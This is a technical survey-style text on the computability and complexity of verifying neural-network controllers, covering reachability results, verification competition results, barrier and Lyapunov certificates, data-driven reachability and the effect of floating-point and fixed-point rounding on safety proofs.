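| Does it converge to the point p? | not without exact knowledge that f(p) = p | if f(p) ≠ p, or a certificate keeps it away | most other cases |
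| Does it touch the edge within T steps without entering? | never | whenever false | every real tangency |
| Is it set-robust? | not in general | not in general | only the size of the gap can be bounded |

A designer is therefore better off fixing a tolerance for the error in each step and using the grid automaton, which always gives an answer.

### Exact methods for rational ReLU networks

When the weights and the plant are exact, a verifier can also use algebra. It guesses whether each ReLU neuron passes its input on or outputs zero. Under these guesses the whole network is linear, and each guess becomes a linear inequality. A linear program then determines in polynomial time whether some permitted input fits the guesses and violates the output condition. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, notes that this also works with strict inequalities. An exact method can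 therefore distinguish touching an edge from crossing it, which is impossible with approximate data.

The number of guesses can make this slow, since n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. Wurm proves that checking whether all permitted inputs of a ReLU network give permitted outputs is co-NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

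For a loop, the verifier can chain T copies of the network and a piecewise linear plant. Bournez and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on T, even for networks with only four neurons per layer and a box of initial states:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty of exact reachability |
|---|---|
| T, written as a row of T marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

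NEXP allows exponentially long proofs and is provably larger than NP. The first two rows differ because a 50-digit binary number can stand for a quadrillion steps.

The box of initial states made this theorem difficult to prove. Only a scattered set of points in a box encodes valid tapes of a Turing machine, and a continuous function that sends every point of the box to a valid code must be constant. Bournez and colleagues' network instead checks the code during the simulation. Its fourth state variable starts at 0, becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The target requires this variable to be 0, so an invalid starting point cannot produce a false "yes".

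Other restrictions on the network's shape do not help much. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify because they compute monotone functions with few linear pieces, but with four neurons per layer the problem is NP-complete. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that the unlimited question remains undecidable even for networks with a single hidden layer, if that layer may be wide.

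The hard cases also do not depend on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds random noise to every weight and bias. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, no exact verifier then runs in expected time polynomial in the network size, the number of bits and the inverse of the noise level for every original network. This result concerns the worst original network, so typical trained networks may still be easier.

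For tanh networks, even decidability is in doubt. Wurm points out that comparing the outputs of networks with exponential-type neurons may be as hard as Tarski's exponential problem, which asks for an algorithm to decide the truth of any statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

Allowing a tolerance δ avoids this difficulty and makes the question decidable. Bournez and colleagues require the answer "yes" if some output lies within δ of the target and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away, and they accept either answer otherwise. This problem is still NP-complete for networks with six tanh neurons per layer, and also for loops when T is written in unary, as a row of T marks.

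If the number of steps has no limit, however, the tolerance has to apply to every step. Bournez and colleagues prove that, with no such limit, even approximating the worst output of an iterated ReLU network to within any error below ¼ is undecidable. A tolerance on the final output leaves intact the late digits that a simulated machine needs, but errors at each step erase them.

Because their networks stretch distances at every tape movement, Bournez and colleagues believe the problem is easier for loops that never increase distances, but they have not proved this.

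### What current verification tools prove

An annual friendly competition tests tools for closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, which tested four tools on 12 benchmarks. Every benchmark has a bounded time horizon, between 0.4 and 40 seconds. Most allow at most 50 control steps, but a balancing task called CartPole allows 500. In the table of questions, the tools therefore address safety for T steps or reaching a target within T steps.

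The tools enclose the reachable states step by step. They report "verified" if the enclosure satisfies the requirement and "falsified" if they find a run that violates it. Otherwise they report "unknown".

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The numbers count instances, because several benchmarks have more than one controller or starting condition. Not every tool attempted every instance. The count for immrax follows the results table of Sasaki and colleagues, which lists two instances as falsified. Their text describes one of these, a task about the orientation of a rigid body, as verified.

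An "unknown" result can mean that the loop comes very close to being unsafe, or only that the enclosure is too loose. The second explanation fits the spacecraft docking benchmark, which no tool solved. Simulated runs look safe, but CORA's enclosure grows too large to prove safety. JuliaReach can prove it if the range of initial velocities is half as wide. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. For CartPole, CORA succeeds only when the initial set is shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 per cent of its volume.

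Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. CORA needs 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller, but 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of uncertain states. JuliaReach can verify only the second controller.

The result may also depend on a seemingly minor modelling choice. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify it. immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and under that model it finds a run that enters the required range too late. An engineer whose hardware matches neither model exactly cannot rely on either result.

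The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become much faster.

### Certificates for unlimited time

None of these benchmarks would reveal a later failure, such as the constructed loop's failure at step 50. To prove safety for all time, researchers train a second neural network as a *barrier certificate*. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) defines such a certificate as a function on the states whose sign marks out a set that trajectories never leave. If the set contains all initial states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe.

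Training a neural barrier certificate usually alternates with verification until a candidate passes. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps by computing the training loss on whole sets of states instead of sample points, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

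Such a proof tolerates small measurement errors if the loop sends the whole set and its edge strictly inside the set, which makes the set a certificate in Collins's sense. If the loop may stay on the edge, as with the interval [−1, 0] in the constructed example, the proof needs exact data.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves safety for all time for a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The proof reduces safety to a condition on a single decision: for every current concentration c up to the safe limit, c plus the peak concentration from the proposed dose must not exceed the limit. Doses are far enough apart that each one peaks before the next, so in the model the concentration from earlier doses can only decline, and the limit holds after any number of doses. The network verifier Marabou checks that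 the network satisfies this linear condition, and the proof assistant Rocq checks that the condition implies safety for all time.

The condition contains irrational constants, which Sirman and colleagues replace with bounds chosen so that any error overestimates the concentration. The proof covers only the values supplied for the patient's absorption rate, elimination rate and blood volume, so errors in measuring them would need bounds of the same kind.

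To prove convergence to an equilibrium, engineers use *Lyapunov functions*, which are zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every trajectory. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function for a differential equation. They split the states into regions on which the network is linear, so they can show that it is positive by checking only the corners of each region. They then bound its rate of change under the exact nonlinear motion. Regions that fail provide counterexamples for further training. They also prove that verifying such a function is co-NP-complete.

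Their method assumes that the origin is the only equilibrium, which approximate data cannot establish. If a small error in a measured parameter shifts the equilibrium, the proof still holds for the model, but the real system settles near the origin or, in a sensitive case, far from it.

### Plants learned from data

When engineers have no equations for the plant, they can compute reachable sets from recorded runs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that enclose every model consistent with the records and a given noise bound. For nonlinear plants, these methods also need a Lipschitz constant L and a distance r such that every relevant state lies within r of a recorded one. Together, the records and bounds determine the plant's behaviour at an unrecorded state to within about L·r plus the noise.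 Like the beginning of a name, they describe the plant only to finite precision. The enclosure is guaranteed to be correct only if the assumed bounds are.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so every state is reachable in a single step. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the guarantee with a probability. For linear plants, they fit a model to some of the runs and use it to predict others. For each predicted run, they record the largest error at any step, relative to the typical error at that step. They then enlarge the predicted sets by one of the highest recorded values. With 59 predicted runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that a new run has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying inside the sets throughout. Fifty-nine runs are enough because the chance that all of them have smaller errors than the worst 5 per cent of runs is at most 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485.

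This guarantee holds for new runs that resemble the recorded ones, but the controller under test may differ from the one used during recording. Huang and colleagues limit this problem by calibrating only the prediction error, which a new controller affects only to the extent that the fitted model is wrong. In their experiments, the sets still contained more than 99 per cent of runs on average after the controller and initial states changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

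The guarantee also covers only as many steps as the recorded runs. If engineers recorded the constructed loop at ε = 2⁻²⁰ for 40 steps at a time, no run would exceed 0.01, and sets calibrated on these runs would not reveal the failure at step 50.

One can also train a neural network to model the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) encloses the reachable states of loops in which both the plant model and the controller are networks. The weights of both are known exactly, but the result applies only to the model. To transfer a certificate U to the real plant, the verifier must show that the model's one-step error at every state in cl U is smaller than the distance from f(cl U) to the outside of U. In the constructed loop with a bias of −2⁻¹⁰, this distance is 2⁻¹⁰, so the error must stay below about 0.001 per step. Recorded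 runs alone cannot establish this bound, because the error between recorded states cannot be bounded without a further assumption such as a Lipschitz constant.

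## When the controller itself runs in finite precision

The theorems on robust systems treat the network N as a function on real numbers, but the cart's onboard controller stores every number in a fixed number of bits and rounds as it computes. A verifier that analyses the real-valued network therefore proves something about a slightly different function from the one that steers the cart.

### Rounding and the order of additions

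*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines the two usual kinds of finite arithmetic. The numbers in a *fixed-point* format are evenly spaced. For example, eight bits with seven after the binary point give the multiples of 1/128 from −1 to 127/128. A *floating-point* format stores a sign, a significand and an exponent, so the spacing grows with the size of the number. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²³ apart between 1 and 2, and 2⁻¹³ apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Converting a network to such a format, especially one with few bits, is called *quantisation*.

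After each floating-point operation, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. In 32-bit arithmetic, this changes the result by at most one part in 2²⁴, except for extremely small or large numbers.

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a program uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic to add 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ from left to right. The first sum lies halfway between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 1. The second addition again gives 1. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 2⁻²³, and the total is 1 + 2⁻²³, which the format can represent exactly.

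A neuron with hundreds of inputs adds hundreds of products, and the programmer rarely controls the order of addition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together among the factors that affect this order. *TAO* (2025) also lists merging several operations into one and scheduling parallel work. The same network can therefore give different outputs for the same input on two machines, or in two runs on one machine.

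### The deployed controller is a step function

A digital sensor has finitely many readings, and each reading stands for a small region of real states. If the program is deterministic, its output is constant on each region, so the deployed controller is a step function of the real state. It is continuous only if it is constant, by the argument about classifiers on a connected box.

A controller that runs in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. Rounding can also reverse the direction of a change. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification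 at the Software Level* that the 32-bit version can decrease. When x increases from 15 by about three millionths, the output falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

The theorems about computable Lipschitz maps apply directly only to the ideal loop. Robustness extends their conclusion to the deployed loop.

### Rounding as a perturbation

Let f be the ideal closed loop and S the safe set. Suppose that from every state x in S, the next state of the deployed loop is within η of f(x). If the ideal loop stays in S even when every step may be off by up to ε, and η ≤ ε, then the deployed loop stays in S for all time.

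To prove this, let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be a trajectory of the deployed loop, and suppose that the states x₀ to xₖ are in S. Each step from x₀ to xₖ₊₁ then starts in S, so it differs from the ideal step by at most η ≤ ε. The states x₀ to xₖ₊₁ therefore form a trajectory of the ε-perturbed ideal loop. All such trajectories stay in S, so xₖ₊₁ is in S. Since x₀ is in S, the whole trajectory is in S by induction.

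The proof doesn't assume that the deployed loop is continuous, so the jumps don't invalidate it. The error may also differ from one step to the next, so the proof covers sums whose terms are added in an unpredictable order. The bound η has to hold only inside S, which matters because a number outside the range of a fixed-point format can produce an arbitrarily wrong result. The same reasoning shows that the deployed trajectory reaches a target if every ε-perturbed trajectory does.

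To find η, let x̂ be the sensor's reading of the state x, with an error of at most σ. Let û be the control input that the program computes from x̂, and let ρ bound its distance from the exact network output N(x̂). Then

‖û − N(x)‖ ≤ ‖û − N(x̂)‖ + ‖N(x̂) − N(x)‖ ≤ ρ + L_N · σ.

If the plant amplifies differences in the control input by at most a factor L_P, we can take η = L_P · (ρ + L_N · σ). An inaccurate motor adds its own error to ρ. Sensor error affects the cart only through the controller's output. For example, an 8-bit sensor that covers two metres has steps of 1/128 metre, so σ is 1/256 metre, or about 4 millimetres. A network with L_N = 10 can turn this into an error of about 0.04 in the control input, even if it computes without rounding.

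### One neuron in 32 bits and in 8 bits

Consider a neuron with 16 inputs. All inputs and weights lie between −0.99 and 0.99, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 4, and the bias lies between −1 and 1.

In 32-bit floating point, let u = 2⁻²⁴ be the largest relative error of one operation. Murray uses the standard bound that the error in a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values. With n = 16 this is about 16u · 4 = 64u. Adding the bias contributes at most about 5u, because the exact result is at most 5. ReLU introduces no rounding and doesn't enlarge errors. The total is 69u, or about 0.0000041. This bound holds for any order of addition.

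Suppose an engineer converts the neuron to 8 bits, rounding each weight and input to a multiple of 1/128, with an error of up to 1/256. The program adds the products exactly in a 32-bit integer, so here the order of addition has no effect. The result can be as large as 5, so an 8-bit output needs the range from −8 to 8, with steps of 1/16 and an error of up to 1/32.

| Source of error | 32-bit floating point | 8-bit fixed point |
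|---|---|---|
| storing the weights | 0 | 0.0625 |
| storing the inputs | 0 | 0.0159 |
| multiplying and adding | 0.0000038 | 0 |
| storing and adding the bias | 0.0000003 | 0.00003 |
| storing the output | 0 | 0.0313 |
| total | 0.0000041 | 0.11 |

The first two entries for 32 bits are zero because the weights and inputs are already 32-bit numbers. The largest entry for 8 bits disappears if the verifier analyses the ideal network *with the rounded weights*, because storing them then no longer counts as an error. This reduces the total to about 0.047.

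In a deeper network, each layer amplifies the errors of the layers before it and adds its own. With ten layers of such neurons, each clipping its outputs to the next layer's input range, the bound on the 32-bit error can grow by a factor of about 350,000, to 1.4. The actual error is usually far smaller, but a proof has to use the bound.

### A safe loop that fails in 8 bits

In the constructed ReLU loop, the rounding error exceeds the margin. The plant adds the network's output b + |x|/2 to the state. With the bias b = −2⁻¹⁰, the ideal loop starting from −1 never enters the unsafe region above ½, even with a drift of d = 2⁻²⁰ at every step.

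If the sensor and the network use the 8-bit format with steps of 1/128, the bias rounds to 0 because it is less than half a step. This removes the designer's safety margin.

The state first moves through about −½, −¼ and so on to −1/128. The controller's exact output there is 1/256, halfway between 0 and 1/128, and the tie rule rounds it to 0. Only the drift then moves the state while the sensor reading goes from −1/128 to 0 to 1/128, because the controller outputs 0 for all three readings. At step 20,480 the state reaches 3/256, the reading becomes 2/128, and the controller starts to push the state upwards. Nine steps later, the state is about 0.64. At 20 steps per second, the loop fails after 17 minutes.

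The perturbation argument shows how many bits are enough. If the step size is s and b is a multiple of s, the sensor adds at most s/4 to the error and rounding the output adds at most s/2. For s = 2⁻¹⁰, the total is at most ¾ · 2⁻¹⁰. This error plus the drift is less than the margin of 2⁻¹⁰, so an 11-bit controller is safe for all time. In 32-bit floating point, the error is below 10⁻⁷.

### A finite controller in an infinite loop

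A controller with one 8-bit input is a table with 256 entries. With four 32-bit inputs, the table would have 2¹²⁸ entries but still be finite. If the plant were digital too, the whole loop would have finitely many states. A deterministic loop of this kind must eventually repeat a state, so running it from a given initial state until then shows every state it can reach from there.

Simulating the constructed loop entirely in 8 bits can mislead an engineer, because the drift of 2⁻²⁰ is rounded to 0 and the state stays at −1/128 forever. The simulation is complete and shows no failure, but the physical loop fails at step 20,489. The physical state takes thousands of values, while the sensor outputs only three.

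A finite controller does not make exact reachability decidable either. In the base-4 simulation of a Turing machine, the controller is a small table that needs only the machine's internal state and the leading digit of each stored number, and a coarse sensor can supply both. The plant holds the whole tape in its real-valued state and multiplies or divides the stored numbers by four on command. Deciding whether the loop reaches a halting state therefore still requires solving the halting problem, which is undecidable.

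Even questions about the finite network alone remain hard. Alsmann and colleagues prove that checking a quantised ReLU network against linear constraints is NP-complete, just as it is with exact rational weights. Researchers often cite a 2021 paper by Henzinger and colleagues as evidence that quantisation raises the difficulty to PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues call this a misunderstanding, because that paper proves only a lower bound and allows requirements about individual bits, which are more expressive than linear constraints.

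### Verified networks that fail in deployment

A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented techniques that efficiently find counterexamples to the soundness of two verifiers. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors inside a verifier's optimisation software. More careful computation could fix this second problem.

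Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that a verifier can correctly bound the output of a real-valued network and still miss outputs that the deployed program can produce. They call soundness for the real-valued network *theoretical* and soundness for every output of the deployed program *practical*. Many verifiers use outward-rounded intervals, which always contain the exact real result. Szász and colleagues prove that for some sums these intervals miss a floating-point result obtained by adding the terms in a different order.

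To test this in practice, they started from a network that recognises handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. They made five versions, each with a hidden fault that a particular precision or order of additions activates. The versions classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly with the fault inactive and 0.11 per cent with it active. For one version running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, processing ten images at a time instead of one switched the fault off.

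Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations missed both the fault that depends on precision and the best hidden of the three faults that depend on order. All ten found the easiest of these three, and four found the intermediate one, which they attribute to luck. None of the eight test environments activated the best hidden fault, so nobody observed that network fail, but the verifiers should still have covered the possibility.

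These networks were built to deceive, but Murray's experiments also suggest how much ordinary networks are at risk. An image classifier is *robust* at an image if no change up to a given size alters the predicted class. For three normally trained 32-bit networks, a search found violations of proved robustness only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, it found none among images from the test sets. After Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding, the real-valued verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 digit images, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. For the altered version of a network that classifies small colour photographs, it refuted 370, or 7.9 per cent. The searches can miss violations, so the true numbers may be higher. Rounding is therefore a small risk for an engineer who trained the network and has wide margins,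 but a network from an untrusted source needs a verifier that accounts for rounding.

### Sound bounds for floating-point networks

Murray's certifier accounts for rounding. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network and separately bounds how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones, both for the given image and for every permitted change to it. It certifies the image only if the margin between the classes exceeds the combined effect of the change and the rounding errors. The rounding bound holds for every order of additions, so the certifier does not need to search for the worst order, a problem that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. The certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexample searches had refuted.

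The cost in lost certificates varies widely:

| Task | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| clothing images | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column uses a 64-bit run of the same network to measure part of the rounding error instead of bounding it. The networks have five to twelve hidden layers with up to 1,024 neurons each. Preparing each network takes seconds to a few minutes, and each input then takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit floating point. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that implements it.

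General-purpose software verifiers are much further from this scale. They analyse a network's C code, including its finite-precision arithmetic. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent.

### Closed loops with rounding

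Engineers accounted for rounding in control loops before they used neural controllers. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) describes how to automatically design finite-precision digital controllers for plants with real-valued states. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) reports a bound on the rounding error of a small neural network from a pendulum-control problem, computed in a fraction of a second. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* (2024) combines reachability analysis of the control loop with a method for generating a fixed-point network that stays within the error assumed in the analysis. Its guarantees cover a limited time.

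Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, prove safety for unlimited time. They start from a *control envelope*, a rule specifying the actions permitted in each state, and a proof that the plant is safe under this rule. They treat sensor, rounding and motor errors as moves of an opponent, and ask whether every state has a permitted action that remains safe whatever the opponent does.

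Some rules that are proven safe are not robustly safe, because small errors in execution can make them fail. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall can only drive towards it, and chooses a speed v for the next T seconds with Tv ≤ p. It never hits the wall if it drives at exactly the chosen speed. But at p = 0 the only permitted speed is 0, and any error in the wrong direction causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because further errors can use up the remaining distance. If the robot can also reverse, a suitable rule tolerates speed errors of up to half the maximum speed.

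A published envelope for adaptive cruise control had the same flaw, since it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, then proved that a newly trained network and existing networks for cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance stay safe as long as their error is within a stated bound. The tool Daisy then generated fixed-point programs whose rounding error stays within that bound.

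| Controller | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Generating the program | Bits, if equal throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control, continuous | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 |
| cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 |
| aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 |
| aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 |

The cruise control networks have 256 ReLU neurons and the aircraft networks have 270 each. Three of the four controllers choose from a list of actions, so when two actions score almost equally, any error can change the decision. The proof can allow such changes as long as it shows that they occur only where both actions are safe.

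A wide margin also allows simpler and faster hardware. For a simple controller of the robot, a tolerance of 0.25 in speed lets Daisy use at most 17 bits instead of 32, and the computation takes 30 clock cycles instead of 68. The guarantee still depends on the plant model and the assumed bounds for sensor and motor errors.

### Does quantisation remove the limits of computability?

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that the limits on computing with real numbers largely disappear under quantisation.

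The first is classification, which on real inputs fails where classes meet, as with tied scores. If the inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, every classifier is computable, because there are only finitely many inputs and a program can store the right class for each. On an unbounded set of whole numbers, classes can still be undecidable.

The second problem is learning a network from examples. For real-valued networks, Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover every network's function exactly from a fixed number of examples, even if the examples are well chosen. For networks with whole-number weights and data, some algorithm succeeds if the examples are suitable. An algorithm can also learn real-valued networks if it only has to match the examples to within a fixed tolerance, so quantisation is not the only remedy.

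In the result on classification, "computable" means only that a correct table exists. For example, with an 8-bit sensor and one fixed loop, the table could record for each of the 256 readings whether the ideal loop is safe when it starts exactly there. Some program prints this table, because it is finite. But filling it in requires answering 256 reachability questions, and no general method answers all such questions.

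Boche and colleagues also prove that quantisation moves part of the difficulty to checking whether the quantised function agrees with the original. Suppose a classifier tests whether x > 0, and its quantised version first rounds x to a whole number, with halves rounded down. The two disagree exactly when x is above 0 and at most ½. Deciding whether they agree at a given x therefore requires deciding whether x > 0, which is the original problem. In general, if a function on the real numbers is not computable, no algorithm can determine for every input whether rounding the input changes the result by less than a given small amount.

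Quantisation thus settles how the controller responds to each reading, but which readings occur depends on the plant, whose state is still a real number.
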